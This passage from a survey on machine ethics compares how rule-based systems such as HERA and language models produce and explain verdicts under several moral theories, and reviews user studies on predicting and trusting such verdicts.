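- **Double effect.** The throw now causes the man's death, which lowers the sum in the fifth condition from +3 to +2. His death is still neither intended nor a means, so the principle permits the throw. Refraining stays "not applicable".
- **Pareto.** Throwing has the good consequence ¬c3 and the bad consequence c2. Refraining has the good consequence ¬c2 and the bad consequence c3. Neither dominates, so the principle permits both.
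- **Do-no-harm.** If an intervention sets a1 to false, the man now lives. The throw is therefore a but-for cause of his death, and the principle forbids it. Refraining causes nothing, so it stays permitted.

The act-deontological principle permits both acts in both versions, because neither act has a negative utility.

Changing one equation reverses two verdicts for different reasons. The throw now causes a death, so the do-no-harm principle forbids it, while the Pareto principle permits refraining because doing so now spares somebody. An explanation that reported only "the verdicts change if the man can survive" would leave out these reasons.

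The altered case also creates a new disagreement about the throw, which all four principles used to permit. Do-no-harm now forbids it, but double effect does not. Both principles count the man's death as bad and as caused by the throw, but double effect's verdict also depends on whether the crew intend the death, whether they use it as a means, and whether the good outweighs it. Causation still explains why the utilitarian principle and do-no-harm disagree, so the right explanation depends on which two rows the user selects.

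A changed fact can matter to a principle without changing its verdict. The utilitarian gap between the two acts shrinks from 6 to 4, and the double-effect sum drops by 1. Suppose the modeller had valued the man's death at −4 and his survival at +4. In the altered case, throwing would then total −1 and refraining +1, so the utilitarian principle would forbid the throw. Double effect would forbid it too, because the sum of −4 + 3 is negative. In the original case, both would still permit it. Step 4 can therefore miss a fact that matters to a principle, so a program should check the reasons as well as the verdicts.

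### Objections labelled by theory

Some systems already generate much of the material for a cross-theory explanation. They build on hypothetical retrospection, a procedure devised by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The decision maker imagines each way a choice could turn out and asks whether, looking back, anyone could fault the choice given what was known at the time. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned this into a program. It produces one argument in favor of an act for each of the act's possible outcomes. An argument for one act attacks an argument for another if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

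- Did the outcome under attack violate a moral principle that the attacker's outcome did not?
- Was the act under attack more likely to violate that principle?

The question about likelihood protects sensible gambles that happen to go wrong.

In the test case, a student asks a university's automated library for help the night before a test. The system detects that all the other students have borrowed the same book. Recommending it would help the student but misuse the other students' data. If the system recommends the book, the student uses it with probability 0.6 and then passes with probability 0.7. Without the book, the chance of passing is 0.3. A recommendation therefore raises the student's chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.54.

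Ignoring the book is objectionable under a consequentialist principle that values only passing the test, but only if the student fails. Recommending it is objectionable under a deontological rule against misusing data, whatever the test result. Kolker and colleagues draw each theory's objections in a different color, so the graph shows which theory counts against which act, and in which outcomes. The program chooses to ignore the book, which has a 0.3 probability of facing no objection, while recommending it always faces at least one.

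The published pseudocode does not quite match the graph. When two theories object to opposite sides of the same pair of outcomes, the pseudocode records neither objection. In the library case, the consequentialist objection would be lost, and ignoring the book would score 1 instead of 0.3. The program would make the same choice but lose the disagreement that the user wants explained. A designer should store each theory's objections separately.

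Kolker and colleagues also sketch a dialogue in which a critic complains that the other act would not have broken a certain principle, and the agent replies that that act was more likely to break a different one. This reply would be a cross-theory explanation. However, the program's question about likelihood concerns the principle the critic cited, so it does not produce the reply by itself.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a later planner that stores the name of the theory with each attack. One test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin. His neighbor Carla has some, but he has no permission to take it. His next delivery is two hours away, and he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour he waits. If he steals the insulin, both survive with probability 0.6, and otherwise one or both die. With each death valued at −10, the expected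 utility of stealing is −5. The expected utility of waiting the full two hours is −8.4, since Hal dies with probability 0.84.

The utilitarian theory gives an objection to waiting if Hal dies, because stealing offered a better prospect. An absolute ban on stealing gives an objection to the theft in every outcome, even when both live. The planner records both objections with their sources, so a program would need only sentence templates to turn them into an explanation.

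The people who approve the system can also rank the theories. An attack on a plan then fails if the plan is better under a higher-ranked theory. If the ban on stealing ranks first, the utilitarian objection to waiting disappears from the record, and a user would not see that the theories disagree. It would be better to keep the objection in the record, marked as overruled, with the name of whoever set the ranking.

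The ranking of the theories can change the plan even when the facts, values and rules stay the same, so an explanation of the change should mention the ranking. In a larger version of the case, Kolker and colleagues used one theory for Hal's self-interest and one for concern about Carla. With equal ranks, the planner chose a plan with expected scores of −8.93 for Hal and −1.10 for Carla. When concern for Carla ranked first, it chose a plan with scores of −10.21 for Hal and 0 for Carla.

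Adding the ban on stealing at the same rank as the other two theories had a less visible effect. The planner still recommended the original plan, which breaks the ban, although its measure of objections rose from 0.109 to 0.237.

### Which theory is right

A cross-theory explanation can show the bystander that the utilitarian principle and do-no-harm differ over causation and over the fate of the five, but it cannot show which theory is right. The two theories disagree about whether causing one death is worse than allowing five, and no fact in the causal agency model settles that question.

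Counting objections doesn't settle the disagreement either, because a program that picks the act with the fewest objections gives equally ranked theories equal weight, which is itself a moral choice. Kolker and colleagues warned in a 2023 paper that combining incompatible theories may lead to "worst of both worlds" solutions, and in later work they leave the choice of theories to the people who approve the system.

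After reading the explanation of the switch, a user may well ask why do-no-harm ignores the five. HERA could only repeat the definition of do-no-harm. Before it could answer, someone would have to add the arguments for and against that definition from moral philosophy.

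## Using a language model to speak for each theory

A language model is a program, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, that learns from huge amounts of text how to continue a given text. Its training text includes much of what moral philosophers have written for and against their theories. A designer can describe a case in ordinary English, name an ethical theory, and have the model write the theory's verdict and the reasons for it. Doing this once for each theory fills a verdict table.

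The prompt can be as simple as the one in *MoReBench* (2025), a set of test cases for moral reasoning in language models. It has one sentence asking for a decision based on a named theory, a paragraph defining the theory, and the case. In one case, the leader of a Himalayan expedition has minutes to decide whether to continue to the summit. Data from the summit could help doctors treat oxygen deprivation, but Alex, the strongest climber, is showing mild confusion. Alex's friend Maya, a physiologist, insists that she can keep watch.

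To use HERA, an engineer would have to build a causal agency model of this case, with numbers for Alex's life, the research and several careers. A language model can work from the story alone, and it can also apply theories that are hard to reduce to a formula, such as virtue ethics.

### Explanations that may not be the cause

HERA computes its reasons from the formula that produced the verdict, so they always reflect how it reached that verdict. A language model generates both as text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes what led to the verdict. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it does. An unfaithful explanation can still be a reasonable philosophical argument, which makes it hard to spot. For example, a model might label the care robot's lie as forbidden in the utilitarian row because people usually condemn lying in its training text, and then generate a sensible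 argument about the long-term harm of lost trust.

A language model can fill the gaps in a story differently each time, so its rows may not share the same facts, as HERA's do. For example, Mr. Smith might never discover the lie in the utilitarian row but discover it in the Kantian row. Some of the disagreement the user sees between the theories would then come from these different facts. A designer can reduce this risk by having the model first list the facts and its assumptions, letting the user correct the list, and including the same list in every theory's prompt.

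*MoReBench* includes an experiment on whether a model's reasoning affects its choice. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a thinking trace, before they answer. Specialists in moral philosophy wrote arguments for both options in 30 two-option dilemmas. The researchers recorded which option a model chose after its own reasoning, then replaced that reasoning with a specialist's argument. An argument for the opposite option changed the choice in 80.7% to 92.3% of cases, depending on the model, while an argument for the same option changed it in 1.3% to 9.6%. The experiment covered three models, but the paper's text and results table list different models as the third.

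The result does not fully support the researchers' conclusion that thinking traces are probably faithful in this setting. The models followed the arguments they received, but their own traces may still omit things that influenced them. The experiment also did not test prompts that name a theory, or explanations written for users. It does give designers a reason to request the reasoning before the verdict, because the reasoning can then influence the verdict.

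### Applying a named theory

Relatively few studies test whether a model can adopt a moral outlook on request. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) reviews 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one examine verdicts and 33 also ask for justifications, but only 13 test whether users can steer a model towards a different outlook through prompts or similar means.

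The theory-specific part of *MoReBench* tests this directly, with 30 scenarios for each of five theories. For every scenario, specialists wrote criteria for good reasoning within the theory and weighted them from −3 to +3. An answer scores 100 if it meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones. Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, decided which criteria each answer met. On a sample from the main benchmark, its decisions matched a specialist's about as well as a second specialist's did.

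| Theory | What makes an act right | Average score, final answers | Average score, thinking traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | its principle is one that everyone could act on | 77.4 | 65.9 |
| Benthamite act utilitarianism | it has the best total outcome for everyone affected | 76.0 | 64.8 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | a person of good character would do it | 73.5 | 58.0 |
| Scanlonian contractualism | it fits principles that nobody could reasonably reject | 73.1 | 62.6 |
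| Gauthierian contractarianism | it follows rules that self-interested bargainers would accept | 68.8 | 56.7 |

The averages cover 14 models, the newest of which, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, date from August 2025. GPT-5 had the best average for final answers, 79.1, and its scores for the five theories ranged only from 76.2 to 81.3. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 64.8, with 73.2 for Kant and 55.6 for Gauthier.

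Length explains some of this, because a longer answer has more chances to meet criteria and Claude's answers were about half as long as the average. The average answer was nearly 5,800 characters, too long for a cell of a verdict table. A designer who asks for two sentences per theory is unlikely to get these scores.

*MoReBench* concludes from models' thinking traces that they favor Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. But in the final answers, which are what users read, utilitarianism is just 2.5 points ahead of virtue ethics, and only Gauthier's theory is clearly behind. Even that gap is hard to interpret, because each theory had its own 30 scenarios, and Gauthier's may have been harder or the specialists stricter.

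Because the scenarios are separate, the test also does not show whether a model can apply five theories to the *same* case without mixing them up, as a verdict table requires. The scores do not measure the accuracy of verdicts either, because an answer could cover most of the points a utilitarian should consider and still add them up wrongly.

### Recognizing a theory in a text

An explanation in the Kantian row might be entirely about consequences. A program that identifies ethical theories could catch this. Aijaz and colleagues trained a classifier on their 450 cases, and it picked the right theory from 15 options 88.89% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing.

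The paper does not give the size of the test set, but every accuracy it reports is a multiple of 1/90, which suggests 90 cases, or about six per theory. If so, the classifier got 80 right. It got 77 right without its scores for the three broad families of theories, 73 without information about the context, such as the agent's intention and the severity of the outcome, and 70 from the wording alone. Accuracy fell each time information was removed, but some of the differences amount to only a few cases.

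The classifier also used another language model, DeepSeek V3 (December 2024), which supplied the scores for the three families. When the researchers could not find enough real cases for a theory, they used DeepSeek to write more. A case written to illustrate a theory is presumably easier to classify than a real one.

The classifier mostly confused closely related theories, such as Aristotelian and Stoic virtue ethics, or act and preference utilitarianism. These mistakes hardly matter for a table with one row for each family. A more serious problem is that the classifier learned to label stories about moral problems, so someone would have to test it again on explanations written by a language model. Even then, it could confirm only that an explanation sounds utilitarian, not that its argument is good.

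### Settling too early

A theory may have no clear verdict on a case. Virtue ethics, for example, might recommend both honesty and kindness to someone who cannot show both. A model that always outputs "permitted" or "forbidden" would misrepresent the theory in such cases.

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar ability, using people's values instead of ethical theories. It collected 345 high-stakes dilemmas from medicine, business, journalism and government, and paired each with 11 descriptions of what a "Character A" cares about. The models had to judge whether this character would find a certain action acceptable, answering "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". Some characters were drawn to two values but put one first, so the right answer was "yes" or "no". For characters who cared about both equally, it was "ambiguous".

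| Model | Correct when one value comes first | Correct when both count equally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.36% | 24.06% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.22% | 51.01% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 96.96% | 12.46% |
| Mistral-123B | 85.22% | 62.90% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek did worse than chance on the evenly balanced cases, where guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time. Mistral, an older model that does not write a thinking trace, did best of all 14 models on those cases. Two people who knew nothing about the research answered a sample of questions from 50 dilemmas and got 92.8% right across all types of question. The models all date from 2025 or earlier.

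Lee and colleagues often found that when the model answered wrongly, it had picked a side too soon in its reasoning and then stuck to it, patterns they call early commitment and overcommitment. In other cases the reasoning included appropriate doubt that the answer left out. One dilemma involves debiting a customer's account without consent so that a woman can keep her job. Qwen3-32B wrote that "maybe the answer is no", then that the character might see the debit as a necessary evil, and finally answered "no", which a verdict table would show only as "forbidden".

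It would help to let the model report that a theory does not settle the case, and to print this in the cell with the reason. But these results suggest that some models will rarely use the option, so a designer should also check for definite verdicts with hedged explanations.

The models also did worse when the question put them in the character's place than when it was about a third party. "What would a utilitarian conclude?" may therefore work better than "You are a utilitarian", although the study didn't test ethical theories. The more strongly a model favored one value by default, the harder it was to steer towards the opposing value. This correlation was weak (−0.243), and among the five model families it was significant only for Qwen and Llama. If the same holds for theories, a model may be least reliable when it speaks for the theory furthest from its default values.

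When a character changed from holding one firm value to caring about two equally, accuracy was on average 42.95 points lower for the new outlook than for the old one. The right answer for the new outlook was "ambiguous", so the drop partly reflects the earlier difficulty with ambiguous answers. But some of the failed reasoning also still relied on the old outlook, which is a good reason to start a new conversation for each theory rather than ask for all of them in turn.

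### Finding the relevant facts

A shared list of facts is only useful if the model puts the right facts on it. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether models can do this, along with other parts of moral reasoning. They had six models list the morally relevant features of a case, give them weights adding up to 100, explain why each one matters, reach a judgement, and identify any missing information. The models were GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newest came out in February 2025, so all six are older than the best models in the other two tests.

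Members of the public then compared pairs of answers, some from models and some from people without training in philosophy. The raters saw one overall judgement per answer, with its features and reasons, not a separate verdict for each theory. In the first experiment, 590 raters compared answers to 12 cases from earlier studies. No model did significantly worse than the untrained people on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four.

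The second experiment used 586 raters and 12 new cases that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant detail. Three models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3) now did significantly worse than the untrained people at identifying what mattered. Claude's coefficient was −0.35, so raters would prefer its answer to the untrained person's about 41% of the time. Once the models had chosen their features, none was significantly worse at giving reasons for them or drawing a conclusion.

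The human answers had an advantage because the researchers picked the best of several for each case. They did this in both experiments, so it does not explain why the models did worse against the human answers in the second. Raters did not prefer answers from professional philosophers to those from untrained people. Either the philosophers were no better at these cases, or lay raters could not tell that they were. Lay ratings are therefore a poor test of whether an explanation represents Kant accurately.

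A multi-theory reasoner is probably weakest at the first step, when the model lists the relevant facts. If the model leaves one out, it will be missing from every row of the table, and the explanations may still read well. The user who supplied the story is well placed to notice the omission, as long as the list appears above the table.

### Checking the rows

Before showing the rows to users, a designer can check them in four steps:

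1. Repeat each query, perhaps 20 times, and count the verdicts.
2. If one conversation covers several theories, vary their order.
3. Change one morally relevant fact and see whether only the right rows change.
4. Have someone trained in each theory mark a sample of the answers.

This procedure is a proposal that draws on the tests above, and no study has shown that passing it makes a table reliable.

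The care robot's lie to Mr. Smith is a convenient test case because HERA's definitions give the correct utilitarian and double-effect verdicts. The table shows the verdicts that a model *should* reach on telling him about the junkyard, in the original story and three variations. The utilitarian and double-effect verdicts on the variations are new calculations. The Kantian row is a judgement based on the definition in *MoReBench*, and a specialist should confirm it.

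| Principle | Original story | He would exercise anyway | The robot really will go to the junkyard | The robot is blue, not white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | permitted | **forbidden** | permitted | permitted |
| Double effect | forbidden | forbidden | **permitted** | forbidden |
| Kantian | forbidden | forbidden | **probably permitted** | forbidden |

**Repetition.** Suppose that the utilitarian row permits the original lie in 19 of 20 runs, but the Kantian row forbids it in only 13. The designer should not print "forbidden" in the Kantian row as if it were settled. The definition of the theory may be too vague, or the model may be filling in the story differently each time. A result of 20 out of 20 would suggest that the model is consistent, but it could still be making the same mistake each time. Some of the runs should also use different wording, because Kilov and colleagues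 cite earlier research in which rewording a case without changing its moral content reversed models' verdicts.

A model can answer for three theories in six different orders, and the order can affect its verdicts. If the Kantian row forbids the lie when written first but permits it when written after the utilitarian row, the utilitarian answer is influencing the Kantian one. Using a separate conversation for each theory avoids this, as long as each conversation includes the same list of facts.

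If the case is changed so that Mr. Smith would exercise anyway, lying totals +4 and honesty +5, so the utilitarian verdict on lying should change to "forbidden". Double effect still forbids the lie, but now because it achieves nothing good, rather than because the false belief is a means to his health. An explanation that still objects to deceiving him *for the sake of his health* would be wrong, even though the verdict is right.

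If the robot's story is true, nobody is deceiving Mr. Smith, and double effect should permit telling him. If the model's explanation gave the deception as the reason, but the verdict in the row is still "forbidden", then the deception probably did not produce the verdict, or at least not by itself. A second objection, such as the cruelty of frightening an old man, may have contributed, but then the original explanation should have included it. Changing the robot's color should not change the verdict.

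**Marking by a specialist.** The specialist should write down what a good answer must contain before reading the model's answers, as the specialists did for *MoReBench*. The specialist should also mark the verdict and the explanation separately. For the Kantian row, one criterion might be that the answer addresses whether the robot is using Mr. Smith merely as a means. A second language model can then apply the same criteria to more answers, with the specialist checking some of its marks. When the supplier replaces the model with a newer version, the designer has to run the checks again but can reuse the cases, expected verdicts and criteria.

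## Testing whether users understand the theory behind a verdict

A user may read a correct verdict table and still misunderstand the principles behind it. Someone who reads that double effect permits throwing the switch might think it permits any sacrifice of one person to save five, and so wrongly expect it to permit pushing someone off the footbridge. A prediction test can reveal this mistake. The user sees the system's verdict on one case, usually with an explanation, and predicts its verdict on a new case. The prediction is correct if it matches the system's verdict, whether or not the user agrees with that verdict.

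Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two versions of the test, adapted from a proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim. In forward simulation, users study some examples and then predict the model's output for new ones. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input with its output and predict the output after the input changes. For a moral reasoner, a forward test could have users study the trolley case and then predict the verdict on the lying robot. A counterfactual test could show them the verdict on the boat case and ask what it would be if the big man had a life jacket.

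### Why clarity ratings are not enough

Asking users whether the explanation was clear is quicker than testing their understanding. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, reports that questionnaires are a common measure of understanding, although people sometimes believe they understand a system better than they do.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested how informative such ratings are by giving some people empty explanations. Their 189 participants practised choosing the best age for claiming US Social Security benefits, then took a test without help. During practice, one group got useful explanations, another got empty ones and a third got none. If the best age was 70, the useful explanation was that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. The empty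 one was that filing at 70 brings the most benefits in the long run.

In the test, people who had read useful explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who had read empty explanations and 2.87 for those who had read none. The useful explanations were significantly better than the empty ones but, on this measure, not significantly better than none (p = .073). The two groups that got explanations were equally satisfied with the program, so asking only about satisfaction would not have shown that the useful explanations worked better. However, people who felt that the practice had prepared them well did make smaller errors.

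A moral explanation can be empty in the same way, even if it sounds like a reason. For example, being told that "throwing the switch is permitted because it satisfies the principle of double effect" doesn't help a user work out the verdict in the footbridge case.

Hase and Bansal asked 32 students to forecast how programs would classify movie reviews or people's incomes, and to rate the explanations on a seven-point scale. They found no evidence that the ratings predicted whether the forecasts were correct. For the reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in forecast accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

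In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand a complex system until they have to explain or apply what they know. They showed explanations of loan-default predictions to 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online, and examined how participants' sense of understanding fell once it was tested. Users' ratings of their own understanding are therefore likely to be too high if collected straight after the explanation.

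### What makes a good forecasting task

A prediction test can also mislead if the new cases are badly chosen. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions, first without and then with its explanations. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With explanations, accuracy ranged from 40% to 84% depending on how the researchers had altered the original question to make the new one. When the two questions were almost the same, people did well just by expecting the same answer.

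Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion people could apply to the new question. That supports printing each principle's rule next to its name in the verdict table.

Hase and Bansal recommend four precautions:

- Test people on different cases from the ones explained.
- Measure how well they forecast without explanations.
- Balance the cases so that guessing the true answer doesn't work.
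- Require a forecast for every case.

Balancing needs some adaptation for ethics because there is no agreed true answer for users to guess. They can instead use their own opinion as a shortcut. Someone who thinks it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge will correctly predict the verdict of every principle that forbids it, without understanding any of those principles.

Replacing the human forecasters with language models would be cheaper but risky. In Hong and Roth's study, a model's forecasts matched people's only about 60% of the time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that the effect of an explanation depends on the forecaster. After training, the models under study wrote confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. These explanations helped weak forecasting models but hurt strong ones.

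The main objection to prediction tests is that they make people study the explanation, which they may not do when they have a decision to make. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the two situations in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, using photographs of meals. In one experiment, people predicted whether a simulated AI would judge that a meal exceeded a given fat content. In the other, they made that judgement themselves with the AI's help. People who were predicting preferred explanations that showed similar meals. People who were deciding preferred lists of ingredients, but they noticed the AI's errors more often when they were shown similar meals.

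This is a good reason not to treat a prediction test as a measure of how well people will decide. But the reversal was in preference and trust, so it doesn't undermine prediction as a measure of understanding. A user who cannot predict a principle's verdicts even when paying attention has not learned the principle from the display.

### The 2022 study

In 2022, Krarup and colleagues tested whether people could predict a moral reasoner's verdicts after reading explanations from their planning system. They recruited 300 people online and assigned each to one of six groups, one for each combination of three principles (act-deontological, utilitarian and do-no-harm) and two forms of explanation. Participants read a robot's verdict on the trolley case, with an explanation, and then predicted its verdict on pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley.

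A plain explanation covered only one act. Under the utilitarian principle, for example, it was that pulling the lever is permissible because saving five lives is better than saving one. A contrastive explanation also covered the other act. Under do-no-harm, it was the same explanation the railway conductor got, that pulling the lever causes a death and refraining does not. Each participant saw verdicts from only one principle, so nobody saw conflicting verdicts from two theories.

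The forecasts differed strongly by principle (interaction F(6, 944) = 33.452). Contrastive explanations did not do significantly better than plain ones at the 5% level, although two comparisons came close (p = .065 and p = .07). Krarup and colleagues conclude that the explanations help people understand the principles behind a robot's plan.

The choice of dilemmas makes that conclusion hard to establish:

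| Principle | Pulling the lever | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | permitted | permitted |
| Act-deontological | permitted | forbidden |
| Do-no-harm | forbidden | forbidden |

Two of the three principles agree about the push, so the test can distinguish only the utilitarian principle from the other two. A do-no-harm participant could also succeed by repeating the first verdict, because a robot that won't pull a lever to save five people presumably won't push a man off a bridge either. Repeating the first verdict also works for the utilitarian principle.

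The most informative comparison is between the utilitarian and act-deontological groups. Both read that the robot may pull the lever, so a difference in their forecasts must come from the explanations. But the correct deontological forecast depends on whether the modeller scored pushing as bad, so a participant could understand the principle fully and still forecast incorrectly, or forecast correctly just by finding the push repugnant.

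Every group received an explanation, so the study cannot show how much the explanations added to the bare verdict. A difference between groups also doesn't mean that participants forecast the robot's decisions accurately. If 60% of the utilitarian group and 20% of the deontological group had forecast that the robot would permit the push, the groups would differ clearly, but 40% of the utilitarian group would still have been wrong.

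The statistics also have problems. The paper reports an analysis of 245 people, but the group sizes add up to 242. Each person gave four ratings, and the degrees of freedom (242 × 4 − 24 = 944, where 24 is the number of combinations of group and rating) suggest that the analysis treated one person's four ratings as if they came from four different people. Several reported F values are negative, which is impossible for a ratio of variances. Their p-values fit t statistics, which can be negative, so these are probably t values labelled as F values by mistake.

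None of this is likely to overturn the main result. Even dividing the F value by four, a harsh correction for four ratings per person, leaves about 8.4, well above the roughly 2.1 needed for significance. The comparisons between plain and contrastive explanations are less secure, because a correct analysis could raise or lower their p-values of .065 and .07. With about 40 people per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if it was at least 0.6 standard deviations, so it may have missed a moderate advantage for contrastive explanations.

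Later experiments on moral advice have mostly tested whether people follow it. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants were asked comprehension questions about who had given the advice and whether it was for or against sacrificing one life. Someone can answer both correctly without knowing what the adviser would recommend in another case. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) tested how AI verdicts affected the moral decisions of 165 people. One participant guessed that the AI's rule was to save as many people as possible, but the experiment did not ask all participants to use such a guess to predict the AI's verdicts. No published study appears to have tested whether users can predict the verdicts of several theories at once.

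### A test for several theories

Such a study could use three of HERA's principles: utilitarian, double effect and do-no-harm. Participants would first study the verdict table for the trolley case and the care robot's lie. The utilitarian principle permits both throwing the switch and lying, do-no-harm forbids both, and double effect permits throwing the switch but forbids lying. Participants would then predict each principle's verdict on five new acts. The correct answers below follow from HERA's definitions.

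| New act | Utilitarian | Double effect | Do-no-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the trolley away from five people onto an empty track | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Rescue one swimmer when the lifeboat could rescue five others instead | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Push the man off the footbridge to save five | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| Throw the big man off the sinking boat, where he alone had a life jacket | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
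| Turn the trolley away from one person onto five | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

The swimmer case is useful because it reverses the familiar pattern of verdicts from the trolley case. Rescuing the one swimmer does not cause the five deaths by the but-for test, since the five would still drown if the lifeboat rescued nobody. Do-no-harm therefore permits the rescue, and so does double effect, but the utilitarian principle forbids it because rescuing the five has greater total utility.

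Each principle permits two or three of the five acts, so "permitted" is never a safe guess. Counting correct cells would still reward people who had learned nothing. Someone who gave a personal opinion in every row, permitting only the empty track, would get 10 of the 15 cells right. Someone who copied each principle's verdict on throwing the switch to every act would get 9. It is better to count an act as correct only if all three forecasts are right. The first person would then score 2 out of 5, and the second would score 1.

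Participants would be randomly assigned to one of four displays, all with the same table:

- the table alone
- the table with an empty sentence for each verdict, such as "this act satisfies the principle"
- the table with HERA's reason for each verdict
- the table with a cross-theory explanation of each conflict.

The table-only group would show how much people can work out from the verdicts alone. The empty sentences would show whether extra text helps merely by making people look at the table longer. If cross-theory explanations are worth the space, the group that sees them should do better than the group that sees separate reasons, especially on acts where the principles disagree.

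All participants would need the same list of facts and values for each new act. Otherwise, a participant who assumed that the man could swim ashore would make a wrong forecast for a reason unrelated to the principles. The act-deontological principle is better left out. Participants could forecast its verdicts only if the list stated which acts are bad in themselves, and that would give away the answers.

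The original boat case would be a good extra question, scored separately. Many users who understand do-no-harm will predict that it forbids throwing the man overboard, although HERA's version permits it. That prediction is wrong by HERA's output, but it would reveal a disagreement about causation, which explaining the but-for test would address. Another candidate is the trolley case in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments* with one person on each track, where the utilitarian principle permits both acts. Users who predict that it forbids pulling would show that they had not learned how it treats ties.

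Before seeing the table, participants should give their own verdicts on the new acts, so researchers can tell whether wrong forecasts lean towards people's own opinions. They should also rate their understanding before and after forecasting, and give a short reason for each forecast. With about 100 people per display, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two groups. The analysis would have to treat all of one person's forecasts as related. Five acts are few, so researchers would need a second study with different stories before generalizing from the result.

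## How moral advice changes users' judgments and trust

A user who can predict every row of a verdict table still has to judge the act. The table may change that judgment and how much the user trusts the system. These effects can go in opposite directions, so researchers have to measure them separately. Influence is the difference advice makes to people's judgments, such as the gap in approval between people who read advice to push the man off the footbridge and people who read advice against it. Researchers usually measure trust with a rating, such as how trustworthy an advisor seems on a scale from 1 to 7.

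To find out how a verdict table affects people's judgments, researchers would have to show some people the whole table and others a single row, then compare the two groups. The closest experiments gave everyone conflicting advice, so they lack a group that saw only one verdict. Most other experiments on moral advice gave each person one verdict per case.

HERA's makers noticed that discussing lying with their robot IMMANUEL helped some people become aware of their own moral standpoints, but they did not compare showing people several verdicts with showing them one.

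### Two or three conflicting advisors at once

Wolff (2026) tested conflicting advice most directly in *What Should (A)I Do?*, a dissertation at the University of Regensburg. In the third of its four studies, participants read advice from an AI and a human at the same time, on both everyday dilemmas and sacrificial ones like the trolley case. When the advisors agreed, participants mostly followed their shared recommendation. When they conflicted, participants relied on the content of the advice and how helpful they found it, with no general preference for the AI or the human. People who felt similar to the human advisor were more likely to take the human's advice, and people who were open to AI and found its advice useful were more likely to take the AI's.

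The result for agreeing advisors should concern designers, because users may well treat two rows with the same verdict as independent opinions even when the principles behind them share a condition, as double effect and the act-deontological principle do.

The result for conflicting advisors is harder to interpret. All the rows of a verdict table come from one system, so its users could only choose between them by content. But people can choose by content without weighing the two sides, for example by picking whichever advice matches an opinion they already hold. The helpfulness ratings are ambiguous too, since people may find advice helpful because they have decided to follow it.

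Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied which of several conflicting answers people prefer. They had 121 people in the US and UK fill in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas adapted from *MoReBench*, each with replies from three chatbots. In one dilemma, the user can go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a presentation for work. Someone who values caring for others above achievement would get these replies:

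- The first bot recommends the party, because being there shows that the user cares about the friend.
- The second also recommends the party, but because turning up demonstrates competence and helps the user's reputation.
- The third recommends staying home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

Participants chose which bot they would ask about a similar decision. The third bot, which used participants' own values to argue for the other option, got 40% of the choices, compared with 31% for the first and 29% for the second. Both differences were statistically significant (p = .006 and p = .002).

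This is mildly encouraging for verdict tables, because it suggests people are willing to hear a case against the option their values favor. But Park and colleagues inferred that option from the questionnaire rather than from participants' decisions, so some people may have picked the third bot because they agreed with it. The study also measured which bot people chose, not whether any reply changed their minds.

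The third bot lost its lead when participants considered giving the bots tasks. They could choose a bot to consult about a new problem, to draft a message or to act for them, for example by screening job candidates. They could also choose no bot, which they did 12% of the time for consulting, 27% for drafting and 38% for acting. People who held one value much more strongly than the competing one were more likely to choose no bot for consulting and drafting. So even if users like reading a table of conflicting verdicts, they may not want a bot to act on any of those verdicts.

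The third bot's replies suggest a way to word explanations of conflicting verdicts. An explanation of why double effect forbids the robot's lie could start with Mr. Smith's health, which the user presumably cares about, and then turn to the ban on bad means. It is unclear whether this would make users take the objection more seriously.

### Conflicting advice in sequence

A talking robot has to give its verdicts one after another, so the last one may count most. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) describes an experiment with 62 US military cadets who had worked with an advisor for three months in a command-and-control exercise. The advisor was a robot with a human-like face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Afterwards, the cadets considered an imaginary war and chose one of five options. Option 1 sacrificed all the soldiers to save all the civilians, option 5 did the reverse, and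 the three in between were compromises.

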